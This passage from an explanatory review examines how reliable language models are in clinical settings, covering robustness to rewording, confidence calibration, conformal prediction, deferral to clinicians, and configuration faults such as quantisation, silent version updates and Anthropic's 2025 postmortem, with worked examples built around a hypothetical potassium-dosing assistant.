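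These figures are average scores, and Joshi reports no flip rate. This matters because a score can rise even when the model loses important information. In one of the study's examples, an abstract about gallbladder cancer was labelled "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a tumour, which counted as an error. When the tester garbled words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model lost the most important word in the text and switched to "digestive system disease", so the score rose.

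### Synonyms and word order

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five old models on reworded versions of 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice medical questions. One version of each question replaced medical terms with synonyms, and another rearranged the sentences. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3, a medical version of Llama 3, and two small models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT.

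Every score fell, most by 2 to 8 points. GPT-3.5's response rate, for example, fell from 99.2 per cent to 96.1 when words were replaced with synonyms and to 94.2 when sentences were rearranged. It is unclear what this drop means, because the paper's formula defines the response rate as the share of valid responses, right or wrong, but a worked example counts a wrong diagnosis as a failed response.

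In the worked example, a 72-year-old smoker has a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original text. When some words were replaced with synonyms, it kept the diagnosis but ignored the required output format, which could stop other software from reading the answer. When the sentences were rearranged, it changed the diagnosis to fluid on the lungs. This is a serious change, but we can't tell from one case how often such changes happen. The abstract includes a warning about dangerous outputs such as incorrect doses, but the results don't include a count of them.

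Some of the synonyms were also wrong. Alkaeed correctly gives "pyrexia" for "fever", but also gives "stethoscope" for "auscultation", which is the act of listening to the body with that instrument. The software chose replacements with similar numerical representations, which related words often have even if they mean different things. Part of the measured fall may therefore be due to replacements that changed a question's meaning.

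### Everyday wording and other languages

Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on *CLINIC*, a benchmark of 28,800 items in 15 languages. They built it mainly from MedlinePlus, a US government health site with professionally translated pages. For one of its 18 tasks, they reworded factual multiple-choice questions in everyday language and measured accuracy before and after.

The languages are grouped by how much text exists for training models. The eight high-resource languages include English, Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, and the low-resource ones are Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. The table gives results for five of the models. Its last two columns are accuracy ratios calculated from the published scores. The first compares everyday wording with the original wording in high-resource languages, and the second compares low-resource with high-resource languages using the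 original wording.

| Model | High-resource accuracy, before → after | Low-resource accuracy, before → after | Ratio, everyday wording | Ratio, change of language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| UltraMedical | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
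| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Everyday wording changed accuracy by at most 0.02 across all 13 models and three language groups. Language had a much larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost half of its correct answers between two of the language groups. A hospital that has tested its system only in English therefore knows little about how well it will work for a patient who writes in Somali.

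The everyday-wording test compares only accuracy, so it could miss many answers that flipped, especially where accuracy was low to begin with. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA scored higher in the four low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. No other model came close to this result, and an error in the questions or the scoring seems at least as likely an explanation as the exceptional robustness Ghosh and colleagues infer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the language gap.

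### Personal detail and writing style

The strongest evidence of unstable advice comes from *The Medium is the Message*. Gourabathina and colleagues used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a GPT-4-written summary of the patient's history, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions that affect only one sex. They made nine changes to each message. A small language model swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedging words such as "maybe", or made the language more colourful with words such as "wow" and "really". Simple rules added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put everything in capitals or lower case.

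Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med) answered three yes-or-no questions about every version: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, a referral or another medical resource. The table shows how much the recommendations shifted for seven of the nine changes, averaged over the models and both sets of messages. The last column shows the increase in patients whom the models told to stay at home after originally advising otherwise.

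| Change | Manage at home, shift (%) | Come in, shift (%) | Test or referral, shift (%) | Less care: newly told to stay at home (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Hedging | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
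| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

The margins of error are wide (plus or minus 4.7 points for colourful language on the first question), so the exact order of the wording changes means little. It is more worrying that most of them made the models more likely to keep patients at home, since random flips would add care about as often as they removed it. Extra spaces also produced about 7 per cent more errors for women than for men, although spaces carry no information about gender.

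These shifts are larger than the results for exam questions would suggest. One reason may be that an exam question lists possible answers, one of which is clearly best, while whether a patient should stay at home often has no clear answer. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions and then use them for quite different work, such as judging how severe a case is. The four models are several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the method would work just as well on them, and a hospital could repeat it with its own messages.

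### Do people change their minds too?

A changed answer is less concerning if a doctor would also have changed theirs. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students and four models the same three questions about 800 versions of clinical cases. Three students read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

The team concluded that models are more sensitive than people to gender and style. Part of their evidence is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the answer to the original case helps predict the answer to the changed one. The team treats a high value as a sign of stability, and the students scored higher than the models.

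Mutual information can mislead when one group gives nearly the same answer to every case. Suppose a model recommends home care for 2 patients in 100 and never changes its answer when a case is reworded. It scores only 0.14 bits, because its answers vary so little. A group of students that recommends home care for 40 patients in 100 and changes ten answers, five in each direction, scores 0.51 bits despite being less consistent. The models in this study did recommend home care very rarely, and on average the students recommended it about 37 percentage points more often. The models' lower score could therefore come from this imbalance alone, and comparing how often each group's answers changed would be more convincing.

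Changing the format of a case shifted the students' decisions much more than the models'. When the students read an AI-written summary of a conversation between a simulated patient and doctor instead of the original case, they recommended more home care and fewer tests, and they agreed with each other less. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that such summaries may obscure or play down some clinical information. If so, the students were reacting to missing facts as well as to new wording. A hospital that gives its doctors AI summaries should test the doctors' decisions as well as the model's.

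### Would these changes occur in a clinic?

Chang and colleagues object that many robustness tests use changes that would not occur in a clinic. Two physicians judged whether the changes in each study were plausible. They did not count incorrect information as implausible, since real notes contain plenty of it. They rated 11 studies as plausible, three as mixed and 19 as implausible.

Of the 19 studies that failed on realism, 15 depended on an intention to deceive, such as asking a model to explain why a wrong answer is right. Three made changes that would not occur in a real workflow, such as replacing medical terms with "[MASK]". The last, MedPerturb, failed because it swapped patients' genders. Experts took part in 19 of all 33 studies, but only eight of those used plausible scenarios.

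On this view, a plausible change is one that ordinary work would produce. Missing information would appear as "not documented" or "unknown". A wrong detail would come from a patient's faulty memory or a rushed handover, and the user would be asking for clarification rather than trying to trick the model. For the potassium assistant, a tester could use notes on the same patient from three nurses, one who writes full sentences, one who writes "K 3.2, E+D, obs stable" and one who dictates. These would test the assistant better than notes with half their letters randomly scrambled.

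The objection is right about much of the noise research. Testing a model on text with heavy random damage shows where it fails, but not how often it will fail on a hospital's own notes. To estimate that, a tester needs to sample real variations in wording in proportion to how often they occur. An automated search for the most damaging wording tests the worst case.

The objection that such changes are unrealistic goes too far with MedPerturb. Its gender swap tests whether men and women with the same illness would receive the same advice, and each version of the case is plausible by itself. The study also includes hedging patients and AI summaries, both of which are realistic, and a single verdict on the whole study obscures this. Chang and colleagues describe their classification as preliminary. It also starts from what a clinician would ask, so it is less suited to a system that reads messages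 from patients, who do write in capitals and use too many exclamation marks.

### When a rewording changes the urgency

The hardest changes to classify are those that a researcher considers stylistic but a clinician might read as a change in urgency. Suppose a patient at home writes, "My legs feel weak and my heart is fluttering." Both symptoms can be signs of a potassium problem. A colourful version might read, "Wow, my legs feel really, really weak and my heart is fluttering!" The instructions for MedPerturb treat "really" and "very" as expressive language that adds no clinical content. A triage nurse might well conclude that the patient is getting worse, and would be right to act on it.

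Some of the 12.9 per cent shift for colourful language could therefore be good judgement, but urgency does not explain it. Greater urgency should lead to more care, and the models became more likely to tell these patients to stay at home. Perhaps "wow" and "hey" made the messages sound light-hearted.

*CLINIC* contains a clearer mistake of this kind. Its consistency task rewards a model for giving similar answers to two versions of a case. In the example Ghosh and colleagues give, the first patient needs long-term aspirin and has never had a stomach ulcer, while the second has had several bleeding ulcers that required transfusions. Aspirin can cause bleeding, so a safe system should answer the two cases differently. The task's written definition is sounder because it calls for adding a risk factor and then cancelling it, which leaves the facts unchanged.

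A tester could ask clinicians to rate the urgency of both versions, without telling them which is the original, and drop every pair that they rate differently. This requires a large panel, because small groups of clinicians can disagree by chance. Suppose each clinician has a 70 per cent chance of saying "come in" to either version, so that the wording makes no difference. If three clinicians vote on one version and three others vote on the other, the two majorities will still disagree 34 per cent of the time, and the tester would drop about a third of the pairs unnecessarily. Showing both versions to the same clinician removes the differences between clinicians, but it also draws attention to the wording.

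Whether a change in wording should change the output also depends on the system's job. The potassium assistant on the ward has a laboratory value to work from, so an adjective in a nurse's note should not change the dose. A system that sorts messages from patients at home may have only the patient's words, so "really, really weak" should count as evidence. The same pair of messages could therefore be a fair stability test for the ward assistant but not for the message sorter.

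## Confidence that matches correctness

Even a repeatable and stable system will sometimes be wrong, so a hospital also needs to know which answers to check. A confidence score is a number attached to an answer, usually from 0 to 1. It should be lower when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

A system with useful confidence scores can be safer than a slightly more accurate one without them. Suppose one potassium assistant gets 92 of 100 orders right but gives no sign of which eight are wrong. Another gets 90 right but flags 15 orders for a pharmacist to check, including eight of its ten errors. If the pharmacist corrects all the flagged errors, two wrong orders reach patients. If the pharmacist instead checked 15 of the first assistant's orders at random, they would catch about one error, and about seven would reach patients.

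### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Testers sort N answers into groups with similar confidence. If group b has n_b answers, an average confidence of c_b and a share a_b of right answers, the expected calibration error is:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where a tie counts as half:

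AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (number right × number wrong)

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues gives no credit for ties, so a system that always stated the same confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

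Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A system that is right 70 per cent of the time but always reports 90 per cent confidence has a calibration error of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. If it always reports 70 per cent instead, it is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score falls to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. But users still can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer.

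A third system is also right on 70 answers out of 100. It assigns 90 per cent confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40 per cent to the other 40, of which 16 are right. Someone who checked only the 40 low-confidence answers would find 24 of the 30 errors.

| | Always claims 90% | Always claims 70% | Claims 90% or 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
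| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) refers to a standard way of splitting the Brier score into three parts. The first is the squared calibration gap, which is 0.04 for the first system and zero for the others. The second, which is subtracted, measures how much the success rate varies between confidence groups, and is 0.06 for the third system and zero for the others. The last is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, and is 0.21 for all three systems. Because this last part depends only on accuracy, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time and always reports 99 per cent confidence gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

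Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. Platt scaling, a common repair, fits a curve that converts a model's stated confidence into the success rate seen on past cases. The curve normally keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC does not change. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images, and one small model had an AUROC of 0.586 both before and after the repair.

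A low calibration error can also hide poor discrimination. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), the SteerConf method had a low calibration error on one set of image questions, but its AUROC was only about 0.70 on each of two models. The paper's own method reached 0.93 and 0.88.

### Asking the model, or reading its probabilities

The simplest way to obtain a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This assumes that the score tracks the model's chance of being right. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy (90.4 per cent) but fifth in calibration, with an error of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate (88.6 per cent) but had the lowest calibration error, 0.060. The average error across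 the models ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

Part of each figure is noise, because even a perfectly calibrated system that always claimed 90 per cent confidence would show an average error of about 0.02 on 100 questions. Boie and colleagues also say that a calibration error of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. That doesn't follow, because a system that was always right but claimed only 90 per cent confidence would have the same error.

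A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested whether a language model could predict a complication of bleeding around the brain. The model's average confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

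A second method uses the probability the model assigned to the token it chose. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared this with the model's stated confidence, using 2,522 US licensing questions and nine models from 2024. AUROC was 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.70 to 0.87 for the probability of the answer letter. For GPT-4o, answers above the best probability threshold were right 98 per cent of the time, and those below it 66 per cent. The published rates imply that a doctor who checked only the lower group would review about 28 per cent of the answers and see 87 per cent of the errors. The team chose the threshold using the same questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

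This method assumes that the probability of a word reflects the probability that the answer is right, which is most plausible when the answer is a single letter. If a model can write either "hypokalaemia" or "low potassium", the probability is split between them, so both look doubtful. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is the chance, before a test, that a patient has a disease. Some suppliers also don't reveal token probabilities, which is why Bentegeac and colleagues could not include Claude or Gemini.

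### Comparing repeated answers

A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers agree. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* describes a version for free-text answers. The model answers each question about a scan 15 times at a temperature of 1, then groups the answers by meaning. Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread across these groups, and is zero when they all agree.

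*Calibrated?* (2026) turns entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. For a question with four options, if eight of ten answers are A and the other two are B, the score is 0.64. The score measures agreement between answers, so it needs calibrating before it can be read as a 64 per cent chance of being right.

The method relies on variation in a model's wrong answers, so it misses consistent errors. These were the most common kind of error among the larger models in Pinhanez and colleagues' repeatability test.

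### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single score, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The tester collects past cases with known answers, called the calibration set. For each case x, the tester calculates the score 1 − f(x)_y, where f(x)_y is the probability the model gave to the correct answer y. The tester then finds the value q such that 90 per cent of these scores are at most q. For a new patient, the set contains every answer whose score is at most q.

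Suppose q is 0.70, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the set. If the potassium assistant gives "dose" 0.55, "no dose" 0.40 and "call a doctor" 0.05, the first two enter the set, and the assistant should hand the case over. If it gives "dose" 0.92, only that answer enters the set, and the assistant can act.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, write the guarantee as P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(x) is the set and α is the permitted error rate, here 10 per cent. The guarantee holds on average over all patients, not separately for those who get a single answer. Suppose 60 patients in 100 get a single answer, and the other 40 get larger sets that always contain the right one. All ten permitted errors could fall among the 60, in which case the assistant would be wrong on 17 per cent of the orders it places by itself.

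The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new patients come from the same mix as the calibration patients. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 94 per cent of patients with healthy kidneys and 54 per cent of those with kidney disease. On a ward where a tenth of patients have kidney disease, the average is the guaranteed 90 per cent. On a kidney ward where half the patients have it, the average falls to 74 per cent, although neither the model nor the method has changed.

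*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on images like those used for calibration, but failed when the images came from a different source or the mix of diagnoses changed. If a hospital knows its mix of diagnoses in advance, it can reweight the calibration cases to match. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new one, which improved coverage on a general knowledge benchmark. Reweighting can't help with kinds of patients missing from the calibration set.

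The other methods offer no guarantee in the first place, but the same problem affects them. A threshold that catches most errors on one ward may miss them on another, so a hospital has to check the threshold on its own patients.

### Studies of abstention and deferral

A system abstains when it withholds an answer, and defers when it passes the case to someone else, usually a clinician. Machcha and colleagues tested whether models abstain when they should. They used GPT-4.1-mini to remove important details from exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human reviewers judged abstention appropriate for 77.55 per cent of the altered questions they labelled. The model abstained on only 13.16 per cent of those questions, and 71.43 per cent of its abstentions were appropriate.

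Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, but abstaining at random would have been appropriate 77.55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the model's abstentions were. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions in which the model abstained seven times, five of them appropriately. Seven abstentions are too few to show that the model chose worse than chance, but there is no sign that it chose better.

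Newer models differ widely in how readily they express uncertainty. *PSEBench* (2026) includes 257 cases where the correct response to a patient-safety incident is "uncertain". GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the models that gave this answer in at least some of these cases. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, never did, and labelled 98.4 per cent of the cases as incidents that must be reported.

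Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let models ask for one more piece of information instead of deciding or deferring. They tested Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra on 50 synthetic patients, revealing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence for each, which made 200 test situations. In 137 of them, at least two models chose different actions. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence.

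Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two choices, to decide or abstain. The table compares the results, using counts calculated from the published figures.

| Qwen, 200 situations | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Right when it decided | 77% | 72% |

When Qwen was also allowed to ask a question, it lost 43 of its original 105 right decisions, and new right decisions elsewhere only partly offset the loss. Its wrong decisions fell by only two overall. It made seven fewer when all the evidence was available, so it must have made five more when evidence was missing, which is when asking should have helped. The patients were synthetic, and Qwen could ask only one question. A system that can keep asking might do better.

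Deferral has worked better in medical imaging, with specialised models instead of language models. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past screening exams. The researchers set the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half. The AI read 38 per cent of exams alone and deferred the rest to two radiologists. The combination found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 for radiologists alone, and recalled almost the same share of women for further tests.

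*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reads eye scans and recommends whether a patient needs another injection for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. When the system referred the 21.6 per cent of scans with middling scores to specialists, its accuracy on the rest was 92.3 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent on all scans. Specialists would have reviewed 89 scans and found 22 of the system's 47 errors. In 20 of the remaining 25 errors, the patient needed an injection and the system would not have recommended one. The researchers used the same scans to choose which scores to refer, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

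These figures hold only if clinicians judge deferred cases as well as any others. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) treats perfect review as an upper limit, because deferred cases are more often ambiguous.

### Safe but useless

An AI assistant that orders potassium doses will never order a wrong one if it defers every patient to a clinician, but then it doesn't help the ward. Testers therefore need to report a system's coverage, the share of cases it answers, along with its error rate on those cases.

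*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) allows this comparison for six models that assign a probability to each answer option. The table shows what would happen on the paper's 1,273 questions if each model answered only when its confidence was at least 0.90.

| Model | AUROC | Coverage | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
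| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 69% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 | 77% | 2.7% |
| Clef | 0.865 | 65% | 3.4% |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 82% | 7.4% |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 80% | 10.8% |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 16% | 3.0% |

Kev 4B comes closest to the useless system. It would leave 84 per cent of questions to a doctor, yet its error rate on the rest is no better than that of GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which answers almost five times as many. A lower threshold would let Kev answer more questions, but it would probably also make more errors, because its AUROC is the lowest of the six.

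The right confidence threshold for acting without a pharmacist's check depends on how bad an error would be. If a wrong order is L times as bad as an unnecessary check, the assistant should act alone only when its confidence is above 1 − 1/L. For example, if a wrong potassium dose is as bad as 50 unnecessary checks, the threshold is 0.98. This works only if the assistant's confidence is calibrated. If only 90 per cent of orders marked 0.98 are right, the hospital accepts five times as many errors as it intended.

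A hospital can instead test several thresholds on its own past cases and choose the one with the best results, so only discrimination matters. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) therefore recommends a method with good discrimination for deciding when to abstain, and one with good calibration when clinicians will see the score.

Average coverage can also hide which patients are deferred. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, deferring 30 per cent of scans cut complete failures from 28.8 to 7.2 per cent, largely by removing patients with small tumours. Deferring these patients may be right, but the hospital still needs enough staff to see them. A potassium assistant with 90 per cent coverage could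 still defer every patient with kidney disease, and doctors on a kidney ward would then have to do most of the work themselves.

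## Faults in how the system is configured

Pan and colleagues point out that a hospital's test results hold only for the exact configuration tested. A configuration fault is a setting, version or connection that is wrong for the system's purpose, such as the potassium threshold mistyped as 5.3, even though every component works as designed. A server that times out is a different kind of fault, because a component has stopped working.

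### The main kinds

| What is wrong | Example in the potassium assistant | What may happen to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding settings | The temperature is 0.7 instead of zero | The same result leads to a dose on some runs and none on others |
| Input limit | The software drops notes that don't fit | A patient whose kidney disease appears only in the dropped notes gets a full dose |
| Prompt template | The assistant runs on an old draft of its instructions | It orders a dose when it should call a doctor |
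| Quantisation (numerical compression) | The hospital tested the full model but runs a compressed copy | The copy misjudges cases that the full model got right |
| Model version | The supplier changes the model but keeps its name | Decisions change although the hospital changed nothing |
| Reference index | The search index still holds last year's protocol | The patient gets last year's dose |
| Units | One program sends milliequivalents and another reads millimoles | Potassium doses stay correct, but magnesium doses double |

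The units fault can stay dormant for years. One millimole of potassium equals one milliequivalent, so confusing the two units makes no difference until somebody extends the assistant to magnesium, for which one millimole equals two milliequivalents.

An outdated index is easy to overlook because replacing a document on the hospital's website does not rebuild the index that the assistant searches. The model may also have learned outdated guidance in training. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on clinical recommendations that had changed. In most categories, the largest version of Qwen2.5 showed more internal conflict over these recommendations than a version a tenth of its size, so buying a bigger model may not help.

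The prompt template is the fixed text and layout into which the software inserts each patient's data. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, presented the same emergency patients' data in four layouts. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and false classifications, ranged from 0.499 to 0.569 on Korean hospital records but barely changed on American ones.

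The instructions can matter far more than the layout. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, asked eight models to remove names and other identifiers from 100 hospital notes. With a basic prompt, about 20 per cent of the removals by one model, GPT-oss-120B, were correct. A longer prompt that listed what to leave alone raised this to 92 per cent, although the team wrote it after studying errors on the same notes. Another of their prompts still contained a clause about medical devices that was left over from an earlier draft and could only cause wrong removals. An export limit had also cut short five of the 100 notes before any model read them.

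### Why the output stays fluent

A conventional program that needs a kidney function value will usually stop with an error if the value is missing. A language model generates a likely continuation of whatever text it receives, so it can still give a complete and confident answer from half a record. Avizienis and colleagues call this kind of failure unsignalled.

Some configuration faults produce an error message. When Palacios and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, it rejected any request that set a temperature, with the message "temperature is deprecated for this model". A hospital whose tests assumed a temperature of zero would learn from this error that it could no longer enforce that setting. But if its connecting software responded to the error by resending the request without the temperature, orders would continue as before, and nobody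 on the ward would know that the setting no longer applied.

### Compressed models

Quantisation stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits. A 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit one 256 and a 4-bit one only 16, so quantisation rounds the parameters. *Quantized large language models in biomedical natural language processing* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B needed about 133 gigabytes of memory before quantisation, 69 at 8 bits and 40 at 4 bits. Hospitals that keep patient data on site often need savings of this size.

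*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) reports similar tests on smaller models compressed with a different program. The table shows accuracy on the same 1,273 medical licensing questions.

| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.2% | 55.5% | 70.5% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 70.9% | 70.4% | Zhan and colleagues |
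| Phi-4 | 64.8% | 64.0% | 62.8% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Med42-8B | 61.0% | 61.2% | 56.9% | Twagirayezu and Mitra |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 59.6% | 58.9% | Twagirayezu and Mitra |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.1% | Twagirayezu and Mitra |

The first row of the table shows that Llama-3.3-70B lost about 225 correct answers at 8 bits but only about 34 at 4 bits, so Twagirayezu and Mitra's conclusion that 8-bit compression is safe for clinical use does not hold as a general rule. Eight bits preserve more information than four, so the cause was probably how the compression software handled this model, not the rounding itself. Two medical models of the same size also did much worse at 8 bits on some tasks and sometimes produced repetitive nonsense.

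The number of bits does not fully describe a compressed model. Zhan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B in three compressed formats on a task that involved classifying cancer research, and it scored 0.350, 0.403 and 0.524. Some compression programs also use sample text to decide how to round the model's numbers. When Twagirayezu and Mitra replaced general sample text with medical exam questions, the 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B's score on the licensing questions fell from 53.1 to 26.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

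Their most quoted result may be their weakest, because both scores behind it are below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. BioMistral-7B, a medical model, fell from 21.3 to 17.1 per cent on a second exam after compression. They report this as a 19.7 per cent loss and conclude that medical training does not protect a model from compression. Their test of 450 harmful medical requests gives a better warning. Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all its accuracy when compressed to 4 bits. However, it refused 30.7 per cent of the requests, down from 37.3, a change that a hospital checking only exam scores would have missed.

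Accuracy losses can also be much larger on clinical tasks than on exams. In a side test by Lee and colleagues, a small model trained for emergency triage assigned the right urgency to 68.9 per cent of cases at 16-bit precision and 43.1 per cent at 4-bit. This was one model on one set of textbook cases, but a hospital that made the same change without testing it would assign the wrong urgency to many more patients.

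### A new model under the same name

Suppliers improve their models regularly, and an update that raises average accuracy can still break cases that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such a case a negative flip: the old version was right and the new one is wrong. The negative flip rate is

NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right)

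Suppose an update improves the potassium assistant from 90 right decisions in 100 to 93. The update may have corrected eight of the ten old errors and introduced five new ones, which gives a negative flip rate of 5/90, or 5.6 per cent. Staff who had learned where the old version went wrong would not know to look for the new errors.

Sheng and Lu compared old and new versions of small open models on general tasks. In one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 problems, and after each update the new version failed 17 to 40 of those. In one arithmetic problem, a teacher taught five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. The old model calculated the teacher's earnings correctly, but the new one counted only one weekday plus Saturday. A dosing system could make the same mistake by confusing a dose per day with a dose per course. These tasks are not medical, so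 a hospital can't use the failure rates to predict the effects of its own updates.

They also looked for warning signs that could be used to send risky cases back to the old version. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' word probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No sign worked best for every update. The approach requires the hospital to keep the old version running and to inspect the internals of both models, which suppliers of hosted models seldom allow.

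### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first was a clear configuration fault: from 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the original request, so some users had far more trouble than others.

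On 25 August, engineers also misconfigured a group of servers, which then occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The remaining bug was a defect in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, rather than a configuration fault. Engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem and removed an old workaround, which exposed the defect. The system then sometimes discarded the most likely next token.

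Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to small groups first, but still took until 4 September to correct the routing. It explains that its tests were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also overlapped and affected each platform differently, so users' complaints looked random. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and would be at least as great an obstacle with patient records.

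The post-mortem gives the share of requests affected but not how much worse the answers were, so nobody can use it to estimate how many clinical decisions would have changed. It shows that a hospital could have kept the same model name and settings throughout and still received worse answers.

### Halving the potassium assistant's input limit

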